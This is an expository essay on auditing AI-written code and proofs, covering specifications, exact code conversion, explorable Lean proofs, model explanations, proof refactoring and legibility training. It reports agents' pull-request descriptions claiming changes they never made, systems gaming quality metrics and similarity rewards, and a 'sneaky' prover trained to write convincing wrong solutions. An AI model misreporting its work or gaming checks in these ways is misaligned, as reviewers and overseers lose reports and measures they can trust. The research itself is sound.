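A contract is very useful for the faster version of the sum, which keeps four running totals. One line states the guarantee that the result equals the sum of the items in the list. Nobody could prove this for the code as written, because it fails on a list of five items. The author would have to repair the code or add a condition that the length must be a multiple of four. Either way, the auditor learns which list lengths the code handles, which tests on lists of 4, 8 and 100 items would not show, and doesn't have to understand why there are four totals.

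The function that adds tax to an order benefits less:

```
total(price, quantity, rate)
    requires   0 ≤ rate ≤ 1
    ensures    result = price × quantity × (1 + rate)
```

The condition on the rate is useful because it specifies that the rate is a fraction, which the code left out. But the guarantee is nearly a copy of the function. Checking it takes about as much effort as checking the code, and if the author has misunderstood the tax rules, both will probably contain the same mistake. Specifications save the most reading when a result is simple to describe and complicated to compute. Much business software consists of rules that can't be described more simply than by stating them in full.

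#### The size of a real specification

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. Gerwin Klein and colleagues published the proof of its correctness in 2009, using the proof assistant Isabelle. The approximate sizes were:

| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Specification of what the kernel does | 4,900 |
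| C code | 8,700 |
| Proof | 200,000 |

An auditor of seL4 can skip the proof, as in mathematics, but the specification is still more than half as long as the C code. For the finite simple groups, by contrast, the Lean code is thousands of times as long as the definitions a reader needs. The seL4 specification is also written in formal logic, which far fewer programmers can read than C. However, it leaves out the data structures and optimisations that make the C code hard to follow, and the proof covers every input. The proof still assumes that the compiler and hardware work correctly.

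A short specification may also leave out things that matter. The original seL4 specification allowed the scheduler, which decides which task runs next, to choose any ready task or leave the processor idle. This is much simpler than the real code, but it would also permit a scheduler that never ran one particular task. An auditor who cared about fairness would need a stronger specification or would have to read the code.

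Further proofs can give the auditor a shorter statement to read. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011), Thomas Sewell and colleagues proved from the specification that, in a suitably configured system, a program can't change data without permission. A security auditor may care more about that claim than about the other details in the specification's 4,900 lines, but still needs to read the definition of permission carefully.

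#### AI-written code with proofs

AI systems now write proofs about software too, and some developers use a second model to review them. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) gives this reviewer the exact theorem and the finished proof but not the conversation that produced it. The reviewer must compile the proof and check that the statement is unchanged and that the proof doesn't rely on a hidden gap. It is instructed not to reject a proof for style if the kernel has accepted it. The verdict includes a digital fingerprint of the file, so nobody can attach the approval to a different proof.

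This procedure suits tasks that come with a formal statement, but it doesn't establish that the statement describes the software people wanted. When an AI system writes the specification as well as the code and the proof, all three can be consistent and still be wrong. Mickus and Petkevičius mention a tool called claimcheck that checks for such errors by translating specifications back into ordinary language, although the contradictory theorem about Fresnel integrals had passed a check of that kind.

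The original request may also be incomplete. Mickus and Petkevičius cite Allaham and colleagues' finding that informal problem descriptions often omit unusual cases that a verifier needs. For example, a request to add tax to an order probably won't cover negative quantities, which can occur when a customer returns something. Someone has to decide how the code should handle them before a proof about the code can be very useful.

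## Readable views generated from machine-optimised forms

When no short statement covers what a program does, an auditor has to read the program, but may not need to read it in the form the machine uses. A readable view is a version generated from the machine-optimised form for people to read. Several designers have proposed letting models keep whatever form suits them and showing people a readable view.

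How much an auditor can trust a readable view depends on how it is produced. A tool can use fixed rules to convert the machine-optimised form exactly. It can also attach ordinary prose to a proof that Lean has checked, but Lean doesn't check the prose. Or a model can explain the code in its own words, with no guarantee that the explanation is accurate.

### Exact conversion

Sun and colleagues designed DualCode to let a model work in SimPy while the programmer sees only Python. One converter turns the programmer's Python into SimPy before the model reads it, and another turns the model's SimPy back into Python. Both follow fixed rules and take less than a millisecond for code of up to 500 tokens.

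The conversion can be exact because the two versions of a program share one AST:

```
Python    if count > 10:
              total = total - 5

SimPy     IF count > 10 START total = total - 5 END

AST       If
              test:  count > 10
              body:  total = total - 5
```

Sun and colleagues prove that this holds for every program. With the last step spelled out, the argument is:

1. The smallest pieces, such as names, numbers and the word `True`, each have one counterpart in the other language, and both produce the same node in the tree.
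2. Suppose that the condition and the body of an `if` statement already have the same trees in both languages. Both grammars then build the same `If` node with those trees as its branches, so the whole statements match. Similar reasoning covers loops, functions and the other constructs.
3. Every program combines small pieces in a finite number of such steps, so its two versions have the same tree.
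4. After parsing, Python's compiler works from the tree. The same tree gives the same instructions, which do the same thing on every input.

The published proof works through only the `if` statement. The last step also has a minor exception for the few programs that look up their own source text or line numbers and behave differently if these change.

A proof about two grammars doesn't rule out bugs in the converter. Sun and colleagues tested theirs by converting programs to SimPy and back, then running them, and the results never changed. But a round-trip test can miss two mistakes that cancel out. If a converter swapped `<` and `>` in both directions, the Python would come back unchanged, but the SimPy would have the wrong meaning.

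An auditor can largely avoid this risk by insisting that the computer run the readable view itself. Sun and colleagues describe two ways to execute SimPy: convert it to Python first, or run it directly. If the computer runs the Python, a bug in the converter may break the program, but the auditor is still reading the code that runs. If the computer runs the SimPy, the auditor is reading a different text, and the audit is reliable only if the converter is.

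Pan and colleagues' tool keeps the original grammar and only removes and restores layout. They compared the syntax trees of their test samples before and after conversion, which is a stricter test than a round trip, and every pair matched. Conversion took an average of 76 milliseconds per sample. Unlike DualCode's converter, the tool also accepts unfinished code. It temporarily closes any open brackets, formats the result and then removes the brackets it added. Unfinished code has no complete tree to compare, so the check doesn't cover it, but this gap matters more to a programmer in the middle of an edit than to an auditor.

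### What equal trees leave out

Two programs with the same abstract syntax tree (AST) behave the same way, but one may be harder to read than the other. The code on the left below is Python as a careful author might write it, and the code on the right is what Python's own tools produce from its AST.

```
Author's text                        Rebuilt from the AST

# flags that both users have set     shared = 12 & 3
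shared = 0b1100 & 0b0011             left = 2 - 4 / 2

left = 2 - (4 / 2)
```

The comment, the blank line, the binary digits and the optional brackets are gone. Gopstein and colleagues used the last two to make confusing code clearer. A tool can add brackets to every such expression, but it can't recover this author's choice to write the number in binary. DualCode's converter returned the same text apart from spacing, so it must keep more than the bare tree. But a converter that deleted every comment would pass a test that compares only trees.

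No converter can supply what the model never wrote. Here is an exact Python view of the ilo function that adds tax to an order:

```
def tot(p: float, q: float, r: float) -> float:
    s = p * q
    t = s * r
    return s + t
```

The arithmetic is now in familiar notation, but the function doesn't show what it is for. It could equally calculate someone's pay, with `p` as the hourly wage, `q` as the hours worked and `r` as the rate of a bonus.

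When security researchers examine a program without its source code, they use decompilers, which reconstruct readable code from the compiled version. Compilation has usually discarded the original names. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) gives the example of `local_48`, a substitute name that shows where the program stores a value but not what the value is for. *DecompileBench* (2025), a benchmark for decompilers, grades uninformative names, such as `v4` for a buffer, separately from misleading ones, such as `error_flag` for a total.

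A model can guess better names from the surrounding code. However, *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering* warns that models rewriting decompiled code to make it more readable can subtly change what it does. It would be safer for the model only to suggest names and for an ordinary program to substitute them. Renaming a function's local variables consistently doesn't normally affect its behaviour, and a tool could confirm that the two trees match apart from the names. The view would then show exactly what the code does, and the auditor would have to treat only the names as guesses.

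### Linking a written proof to a checked one

Ordinary prose has no abstract syntax tree, so no one can convert a Lean proof into it with the same guarantee. In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) compromise by starting with a proof in ordinary language, having a model write a matching Lean version, and using that version to answer questions about the prose.

One example is the theorem that if a whole number *x* is greater than 2, then *x*² − 1 is not prime. The reader picks a value of *x* with a slider, and the page shows each step of the written proof worked out for that value. The table illustrates this with the usual proof and simplified Lean.

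| Written step | Claim in Lean | With *x* = 5 | With *x* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let *n* be *x*² − 1 | `n = x^2 - 1` | *n* = 24 | *n* = 3 |
| *n* is (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1) | `n = (x - 1) * (x + 1)` | 24 = 4 × 6 | 3 = 1 × 3 |
| Both factors exceed 1 | `1 < x - 1 ∧ 1 < x + 1` | True | False, as *x* − 1 = 1 |

Setting *x* to 2 breaks the theorem's assumption, and the reader can see which step needed that assumption. A reader can also click on a claim to find the earlier steps it relies on and the later ones that use it. In Green's terms, this makes the proof's hidden dependencies visible.

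The system prepares a proof in four stages:

1. Claude Code writes a Lean proof that follows the prose. It has to make the same claims in the same order, state each with `have`, and label each group of claims with the written step it belongs to.
2. GPT-5.1 links the claims and variables in Lean to phrases in the written proof.
3. The system compares the proof states before and after each tactic to work out which facts the tactic used and which it added.
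4. The system runs the proof with *x* fixed, so that Lean reduces a claim such as `n = x^2 - 1` to `n = 3`. GPT-5.1 writes sentences with gaps in them, and an ordinary program fills the gaps with Lean's values.

Models therefore supply the links and the wording, while Lean does the arithmetic. This works only if the Lean proof is written with the page in mind, because the page displays intermediate claims like `hac`, which often make a proof slightly longer. If the proof were just the word `omega`, the page would show nothing between the assumptions and the conclusion.

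#### The user study

Kambhamettu and colleagues tested the system on 16 computer science undergraduates. Each student spent 15 minutes studying one pair of short proofs with the system and 15 minutes studying another pair as plain written proofs with Google's Gemini chatbot. The students then answered questions from memory.

An instructor compared the students' descriptions of the proofs in pairs, without knowing which tool each student had used. The instructor preferred the description written after using the new system in 77.5% of comparisons for one task and 90% for the other. On the remaining questions, such as why an assumption was necessary, students averaged 2.59 out of 3 with the new system and 1.67 with the chatbot. They were no better with the new system at putting the scrambled steps of a proof back in order.

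The formal proof may have helped mainly by making examples quick to try. On average, the students looked at 10.8 examples with the new system but asked the chatbot only 2.8 questions. Most began by trying values that broke the theorem's assumptions, as a good auditor would.

The study is fair evidence that such a view helps people understand why a theorem is true, though the sample was small and the proofs were elementary. Because the proofs were also correct, the study didn't test whether people would notice an error.

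#### Where the link can fail

The kernel checks the Lean proof, but only models have compared it with the prose. Kambhamettu and colleagues found a mismatch when they tried the theorem that *n*² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd *n*. The written proof factored the expression into (*n* + 1)(*n* − 1), while the Lean proof replaced *n* with 2*k* + 1. Both approaches work:

```
Written proof   n + 1 and n − 1 are neighbouring even numbers,
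                so one is divisible by 4 and the other by 2

Lean proof      n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1), and k(k + 1) is even
```

If the written proof wrongly said that both factors are divisible by 4, the theorem would still be true, and the Lean proof would still pass because it never uses that claim. A reader who saw that Lean had accepted "the proof" could then believe the false step.

The dependency links can also be wrong. Kambhamettu and colleagues report a figure for only one proof from the study, in which the system recovered 19 of 22 links. Tactics such as `omega` are especially difficult because they finish a goal without stating a new fact, so comparing proof states doesn't show which facts they used. The researchers plan to read the dependencies from the proof term instead, which should be more reliable because the term records every fact the proof uses.

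They consider a wrong worked example the most harmful kind of error, because the formal proof behind it may give it "unwarranted credibility". The reader sees text that the kernel never checked, as with misleading displays in proof assistants, so an auditor who wants to know what has been proved still has to read the formal statement.

### Explanations written by a model

The software developer Geoffrey Huntley wants to drop the requirement that code be readable. He argues in *software doesn't need to be readable anymore. it needs to be explainable* (2026) that for forty years people designed nearly everything in computing for a human reader, writer or operator. Now that AI agents do much of this work, he thinks those decisions are open to revision. Anyone who wants to understand code can ask a model to explain it at whatever level they like.

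Generated explanations would help outsiders. An auditor who sees one APL program a year could ask what `2⌽⍳5` means instead of learning the language. Explanations could also settle the old conflict between experts and newcomers over terse notation.

Huntley demonstrates the idea with a function he deliberately made obscure, written in Haskell, a language many programmers find difficult. A model generates an explanation that the function sorts the letters of a string alphabetically, along with a Python version that uses descriptive names. The explanation is right about the result and far easier to follow than the original code.

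It also contains a mistake. One part of the Python passes through the letters once, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. According to its description, it also reports whether anything moved, and the code stores this report in a variable called `moved`. But this is what it returns:

```
one_pass("ba")   gives   False, "ab"    (a letter moved)
one_pass("ab")   gives   True,  "ab"    (nothing moved)
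```

The variable `moved` is true only when nothing moved, so anyone who relied on its name when changing the code would probably break it. Because this explanation is itself a program, an auditor could run it and the Haskell on thousands of strings and confirm that their outputs match. That test would never reveal the misleading name, because the name doesn't affect the output.

#### How accurate the explanations are

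Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, tested whether a model's summary describes what code does or what it appears meant to do. They asked a model to summarise a program, made a small edit that changed the program's behaviour, and asked for a new summary. A person then checked whether the two summaries revealed the change. In one case, a function returned the first item in a list, which was the smallest. After an edit made the function return the last item instead, GPT-4 still said that it returned the smallest.

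On 150 edits to short programs written by people, GPT-4's summaries revealed the change 49.3% of the time and GPT-5.2's 85.3%. In some failures, both summaries were true but too general to mention the relevant detail. In others, the model described the standard version of a familiar algorithm instead of the altered code. Text inside the program could also mislead GPT-4. When an edited program printed the contents of customers' shopping carts but kept the label "Wallet:", GPT-4 said it printed their wallet balances.

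Summaries of longer programs missed far more changes. In a separate set of programs, GPT-4's summaries revealed 76.5% of changes to single functions but only 17.3% of changes to programs that do several things at once. Khatib and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.2 on these programs, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 supports Huntley's view that explanations can become good enough to use. People also often misread code, even short functions. Still, GPT-5.2's summaries missed about one change in seven under easy conditions, and readers can't tell from the summaries which changes are missing.

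Coding agents also describe their own work when they submit a pull request, which is a proposed change that other people can review. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by agents and classed 1.7% of the descriptions as badly inconsistent with the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The researchers also sorted 432 faulty or partly faulty descriptions by hand. The most common problem was that they described changes the agent hadn't made, which happened in 45% of them.

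The 1.7% figure is weak evidence about subtle errors. The automatic score compared the length of the description with the size of the change, the kinds of file each involved, and the type of task, so it could not have detected a description that said "adds tax" when the code multiplied by the quantity. In a hand-labelled sample, it missed nearly half of the bad descriptions, and about a quarter of those it flagged were acceptable. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally fit their changes, but it measured similarity, which is high whenever the description and the code concern the same subject.

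#### Whether explanations help reviewers find faults

A model's explanation is most useful when it points to a specific fault, because the auditor can then check it. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) had models review programs containing planted faults. The models accepted 1.0% of the faulty programs when they gave only a verdict and 0.8% when they also had to explain the verdict and propose a fix, so the explanations did little to help them catch faults. But when a model correctly rejected a program, other models judged that its explanation nearly always identified the planted fault. A developer could also run the proposed fix against the program's tests.

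False alarms remain a problem. With explanations and fixes, the models rejected 16% of the correct programs. If ten programs in a hundred were faulty, the models would reject about ten faulty programs and about 14 correct ones, and a person would have to tell them apart.

Explanations that report no problems are much harder to check. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition the result should satisfy, so it works as a small specification. The programmers saw a correct function and an assertion written by a model, and had to say whether the assertion was right.

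Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but caught only 49% of the wrong ones, and were about equally confident either way. In the worst case, only 10% noticed the error in an assertion about a function that returns the items two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function should return a single 1, but the assertion required two. People who check a specification instead of the code could make similar mistakes, because they still have to judge the specification correctly.

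Some of the assertions came with an explanation in ordinary language. Overall, explanations didn't make the programmers more accurate. The most harmful ones were true but left out one of the assertion's conditions. With these, the programmers judged 54.3% of assertions correctly, reliably worse than with complete explanations. They scored 62.7% with no explanation, although that difference could be due to chance. Yet the incomplete explanations made them more confident than having none, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99. Overly general summaries, one of the faults Khatib and colleagues found in models, can therefore mislead a reviewer.

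The researchers also asked ten other programmers to think aloud. When these programmers decided that an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked through an example that broke it. They were wrong in seven of the 12 cases where they relied on intuition. This may be why the students using explorable proofs did well, since that system lets them try examples with almost no effort.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) gave 34 participants an AI reviewer's recommendations to accept or reject real code changes. Participants reported trusting the reviewer more when its recommendations came with explanations.

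| What the AI provided | Trust, out of 5 | Decisions that followed its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Recommendation and comments | 3.77 | 89% |
| The same, with detailed explanations beside the code | 3.99 | 77% |

Agreement with the AI fell and trust in it rose when explanations were detailed, so the detail may have encouraged people to argue with the AI, but neither difference was statistically reliable. Every recommendation matched what the project's maintainers had decided, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help people reject bad advice, which is what an auditor would most need to know.

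### Which audit questions each view can answer

| View | Does it pass the check? | What does it do or claim? | Why does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conversion | Tests give the same result on either form | Yes, as well as ordinary code would show | Only as far as names and comments survive |
| Prose linked to a Lean proof | The kernel answers for the Lean version only | The reader still needs the formal statement | Yes, where the links are right |
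| A model's explanation | No, though it can point to a fault worth testing | Only as a claim to check against the code | Often, but it may describe the intended code |

Huntley's proposal therefore works better for learning than for auditing. A person who wants the gist of a program can accept an explanation that is usually right. An auditor looks for places where the code departs from what people expect, and a model that describes the expected code rather than the actual code will miss them. The auditor could check the explanation against an exact view, but only if someone is still willing to read that view.

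## Rewriting and training AI output to be easier to read

An exact conversion reproduces any fault in the original code or proof. To remove such faults, developers can rewrite the model's output or train the model to write more clearly. To do either automatically across thousands of programs or proofs, they need a numerical measure of readability, which Green's cognitive dimensions don't provide.

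### Putting proof steps in a better order

Babbage worried about how much a reader has to remember. In *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (2026), Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah define two measures of this that a computer can calculate. They compare a proof to a lecture at a chalkboard, where the lecturer writes up each result and erases it once no later step needs it. The peak cost is the largest number of results on the board at once. The cumulative cost is the sum of the number of results on the board after each step.

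Their smallest example has four steps. A and B are assumptions, C follows from B, and D follows from A and C. Here it is in two orders, with some arithmetic filled in:

```
                        Board   Cost                            Board   Cost
A  n is even            A       1       B  m is at least 4      B       1
B  m is at least 4      A, B    2       C  m² is at least 16    C       1
C  m² is at least 16    A, C    2       A  n is even            A, C    2
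D  both A and C hold    D       1       D  both A and C hold    D       1
                        Total   6                               Total   5
```

The peak cost is 2 in both orders, but on the left the reader has to remember "*n* is even" through two lines that don't use it.

Metamath, the proof assistant in the paper's title, produces many proofs like the one on the left. Its checker keeps results in a stack. To apply a theorem, it takes the premises off the top of the stack and puts the conclusion in their place. The premises must be in the order the theorem lists them, so the order of a proof's steps depends on how someone happened to write those lists. This makes checking simple, but by Lindsay and colleagues' measures, it is about as good for readers as a random order. In Metamath's proof that there is no largest prime, the first step introduces a fact that the proof doesn't use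 until step 48.

The reordering program works back from the conclusion. When a step has several premises, it usually starts with the premise whose proof needs the most places on the board. Suppose that proving P takes three places and proving Q takes one. If P comes first, only its result stays on the board while Q is proved, and the peak is 3. If Q comes first, its result takes up a place the whole time P is being proved, and the peak is 4. The rule comes from a 1970 method by Sethi and Ullman for calculating arithmetic expressions using less computer memory, and it may also reduce how much a reader has to remember.

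Lindsay and colleagues tried several versions of the program on Metamath's set theory library. The table shows the results for one of the best. The lowest possible peak is the largest number of premises that any single step needs.

| | Proofs that use each result once | Other proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of proofs | 29,338 | 17,910 |
| Average reduction in peak cost | 12% | 24% |
| Average reduction in cumulative cost | 14% | 25% |
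| Proofs whose cumulative cost rose | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| Proofs with the lowest possible peak, before | 55% | 4% |
| Proofs with the lowest possible peak, after | 86% | 21% |

Reordering the whole library took less than four seconds. In the proof about primes, the early fact moved to step 47, the peak fell from 9 to 6 and the cumulative total fell from 224 to 137. Reordering could improve many other proofs only slightly, because half the proofs in the library have 15 steps or fewer.

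Karol Pąk had worked on the same problem for the proof assistant Mizar. His rule was to introduce each premise shortly before the step that uses it. He also proved that several versions of the problem of finding the best order are NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Lindsay and colleagues therefore settle for good orders instead of the best ones.

Pąk's rule concerns the distance between a premise and its use, while the new measures concern how much the reader has to remember in the meantime. The rule and the measures usually agree, but in one Metamath proof the reordering cut the peak load from 5 to 4 and the cumulative load from 24 to 21 while the average distance rose from 2.6 to 2.7. The two measures can also conflict. In another proof, the cumulative load fell from 31 to 27 but the peak load rose from 3 to 4.

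Only experiments on readers could settle which measure to prefer. Pąk and a colleague designed one that was still in progress in 2016. Lindsay and colleagues cite it without giving a result, and they did not test their own measures on readers. They call these measures proxies for mental effort, but the proxies may be poor, because they count "*n* is even" and a three-line formula as one item each. They also assume that the reader knows when it is safe to forget something, as the audience does when the lecturer erases it. Even if reordering doesn't help readers, it doesn't harm an audit, because it keeps every step of the proof.

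### Reusable lemmas and shorter proofs

Reordering a proof's steps can't help much if the steps themselves are poorly chosen. Aryal found that AI-written proofs repeat arguments that a person would have turned into a lemma, and reordering would not remove that repetition.

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, describe a tool that tries to supply the missing lemmas. It runs on Claude Code and works in four stages:

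1. It picks out parts of a Lean proof that establish something in their own right and turns each into a separate theorem.
2. It searches mathlib for related results and designs more general lemmas to cover those theorems.
3. It proves the lemmas.
4. It rewrites the original proof to use the lemmas and deletes the temporary theorems.

A second model gives advice in the first two stages. It doesn't have to deal with Lean's error messages, so it can concentrate on the mathematics.

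The paper's main example is a 1968 problem from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. A set is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that closes in on some member of the set. The problem is to show that, for any list K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on of compact sets of fractions, there is a compact set of fractions that doesn't fit inside any of them. Written in words, the proof is short. For each *n*, choose a fraction that is outside Kₙ and within 1/(*n* + 1) of 0. These fractions, together with 0, form a compact set, which can't fit inside any Kₙ because it contains a fraction that Kₙ lacks.

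An AI-written Lean version took 86 lines, many of which proved from first principles that the new set is compact. When Fu and colleagues asked Claude Code to improve the proof with a standard set of instructions, it moved that argument almost unchanged into a lemma that was useful only for this problem, and the result had 84 lines. Proof-Refactor instead wrote a general lemma that a sequence converges to a point if its *n*th term is always within 1/(*n* + 1) of that point. Mathlib already contains a proof that a convergent sequence and its limit form a compact set, so the main proof could establish compactness in one line. This version had 52 lines, and its main proof follows the informal argument quite closely.

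An AI judge scored the results on 96 AI-written proofs from PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems, and 12 from the 2025 competition.

| | Claude Code | Proof-Refactor |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, PutnamBench | 3.75 | 4.19 |
| Human readability, PutnamBench | 3.67 | 4.18 |
| Reduction in words, PutnamBench | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Overall quality, 2025 problems | 3.96 | 4.27 |
| Human readability, 2025 problems | 3.99 | 4.26 |
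| Reduction in words, 2025 problems | 8.3% | 4.5% |

On the 2025 problems, Proof-Refactor's proofs scored higher than Claude Code's, although Claude Code's were shorter. However, a model judged "human readability". In a human review of 28 problems, the preferred version matched the judge's choice in 75% of cases, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. The judge's instructions also reward natural, general lemmas, which Proof-Refactor is designed to write. The paper reports a further test in which the full system won 39.1% of its comparisons and lost 52.2%, which is hard to reconcile with the average gain unless the wins were much larger than the losses. These problems make the scores less persuasive than the worked example.

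Other tools aim for shortness. Fu and colleagues describe ProofOptimizer, a 2025 system whose developers trained it on shortened proofs and rewarded it for cutting length. A 2026 contest called Lean Refactor Arena added two more aims, lower checking cost and compatibility with different versions of Lean. Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak (2026), in *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen*, describe the winner of the contest's track for open-source models. It tried to maximise this score:

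```
length     = 100 × (1 − new symbols / old symbols)
speed      = 100 × (1 − new work / old work)
versions   = 100 × (Lean versions that accept the proof / versions required)
score      = (length + speed + versions) / 3
```

The system averaged 82.2 on the contest's 60 proofs. Every new proof passed on every required version, so the scores for length and speed must have averaged about 73. This means the system cut the text and the work by an average of nearly three quarters.

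The formula doesn't measure how easy a proof is to read. Comments don't affect the score, and a name counts as one symbol whatever its length, so there is no reason to shorten names. But intermediate claims add to the count. After the model had finished, an ordinary program made sixteen passes over each proof. One pass tried deleting these claims, and another tried inserting their proofs where the claims were used.

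A small theorem shows what this can cost a reader. For any real numbers *x* and *y*, 2*xy* is at most *x*² + *y*². These three Lean proofs could all follow the statement:

```
by
  have square : 0 ≤ (x - y)^2 := sq_nonneg (x - y)
  have expanded : (x - y)^2 = x^2 - 2*x*y + y^2 := by ring
  linarith

by nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]

two_mul_le_add_sq x y
```

The three versions contain about 48, 10 and 3 symbols by the contest's counting rule. The longest gives the whole argument, which is that a square can't be negative and expanding this one gives the result. The middle version keeps the key idea as a hint to a tactic, and an experienced reader could fill in the rest. If Lean accepted the proof without the hint, the clean-up program would delete it too. The shortest version just cites mathlib's own copy of the theorem, which is best for someone who wants to use the result but gives no explanation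 of why it holds.

Shortening a proof can help when it removes padding, and much of the 86-line proof was padding. But a length score rewards cutting explanation just as much as cutting padding.

### Asking for more readable code

Coding agents sometimes try to make code more readable. In *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) searched the descriptions of nearly 1.4 million changes by agents for words such as "readability" and "clarity", and found 4,115 matches, or about 0.3%. They then sorted a sample of 231 changes to Python code by hand and compared measurements of the code before and after 403 changes.

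The agents mostly chose sensible targets. About 42% of the changes in the sample dealt with complicated or overlong logic, compared with 18% in an earlier study of human programmers. Needlessly complex logic was also the most common fault that Ye and colleagues found in AI-written code. The agents improved names less often than people did, in 14% of changes compared with 20%.

The measurements got worse more often than they improved. The code became longer in 71.5% of changes. Its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent routes through the code, rose in 42.7% and fell in 9.7%. A standard maintainability index, which combines length and complexity with other measurements, got worse in 56.1%.

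Some of this increase may be harmless. Even a function with no branches has a complexity of 1, so splitting a long function in two can raise a file's total while making each piece easier to follow. An agent may also have added a feature in the same change. The study is good evidence that agents tend to add code when they tidy up, but because no readers took part, it is weak evidence that they make code harder to read.

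*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for making AI-written code more readable, faster or more secure, then retested many of them under equal conditions. When a model had one attempt at a program, instructions to write high-quality code increased the number of maintainability problems that an automatic analyser reported. This happened with every model in the main comparison.

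Many of the more elaborate techniques call a model several times, so Kadam compared them with a simple method that uses the same number of calls. This method generates several programs and keeps the one that ranks best, giving weight to the analyser's findings. In a test of 66 techniques on one model, only one clearly beat this method at its own goal, about as many as chance would produce.

Kadam also found that systems tend to exploit any single automatic measure of quality. Feeding the analyser's warnings back to a model reduced the number of warnings, but an AI judge rated the resulting code lower for every model. Some of the studies reported fixes that passed an analyser's checks but did not satisfy human reviewers, and others reported models that learned to write trivial code.

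*LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* describes an attempt to have agents clean up decompiled code without changing what it did. The researchers rewarded agents when the code compiled to something close to the original program. The similarity score rose from between 0.5 and 0.7 to between 0.85 and 0.95, but the code became harder to read, because code that imitates the machine compiles to a closer match. In one function, which added up a list, an agent replaced the clear names `result` and `i` with `rax`, the name of a storage location on the processor, and turned `arr[i]`, which means item *i* of the list, into a calculation of a memory address.

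The researchers' remedy was a new score that combines several measurements. It rewards code that has a simple structure, that a small language model can easily predict, and that lacks the patterns typical of decompiler output. The score falls by 90% if the compiled program is less than 85% similar to the original. An agent would find it harder to exploit all of these measurements at once, but the score still reflects its designers' idea of readability.

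#### Steering a model while it writes

In *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, Gao, He and colleagues (2026) change the model's internal state instead of its instructions. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The team gave models pairs of Python snippets that differed in one respect, such as whether they had comments, and recorded how the numbers differed. The main pattern in these differences defines a direction. Adding a multiple of the direction for comments to the model's internal numbers pushes the model towards code with more comments, and a larger multiple has a stronger effect.

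The team found directions for comments, names and cyclomatic complexity, and kept them at right angles to limit interference. The method needs no retraining, so a beginner could ask for more comments and an expert for fewer. Stronger steering reduced accuracy, but at the team's recommended settings the drop was 0.28% to 0.95% for three models with 13 or 14 billion parameters.

These figures are weak evidence about finished programs. The team measured correctness by asking a model which of four programs solved a problem, and measured readability largely by asking it whether a snippet had, for example, good names. Steering also made the models assign more probability to readable code, but no person read anything the models wrote.

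The choice of target also matters, because steering a model towards more comments that repeat the code would improve its score but give people more to read. One of the well-commented examples has a single line that reverses the words in a sentence, under the comment "Split string into words, reverse their order, and join back with spaces". The comment repeats the code, a fault that Ye and colleagues often found in AI-written code.

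### Training a model to be checkable

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a large model to write solutions that a much weaker model could check. They didn't specify what readable text looks like, but hoped that people would also find the solutions easier to check.

Researchers first rewarded a model only for right answers to school arithmetic problems. Its answers improved, but it started to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

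The researchers then set up a game between the large model, called the prover, and a small verifier that estimates whether a solution is right. The prover's instructions assign it one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong ones that do. The reward worked like this:

| Solution | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
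|---|---|---|
| Right, and more convincing than average | Reward | Penalty |
| Wrong, and more convincing than average | Penalty | Reward |
| Less convincing than average | Fixed penalty | Fixed penalty |

After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mix of solutions that included the sneaky prover's latest ones. A verifier trained on more of these is harder to fool, so the sneaky prover has to produce subtler errors and the helpful prover has to make sound reasoning easier to recognise.

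Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and many more of them were right. But the prover still got fewer answers right than the model trained only for correctness, about 60% compared with 80%, according to later researchers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

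The game worked when the verifier's initial training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used for the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were often right but hard for people to read. The researchers couldn't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause, but the result suggests that a checker has to be able to follow clear writing while being too weak to manage without it.

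Training also had to reward correct answers. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier. Against small verifiers from the early rounds, its accuracy fell below 20%. Rewarding writing only for looking sound to a checker is therefore dangerous.

The training also has the side effect of making the sneaky prover good at writing plausible errors. In a pilot study, people caught fewer of its errors in later rounds, though the researchers say the study had design flaws. One of the sneaky solutions mistranslated the words of a problem into equations, a kind of error that Lean's kernel can't catch either.

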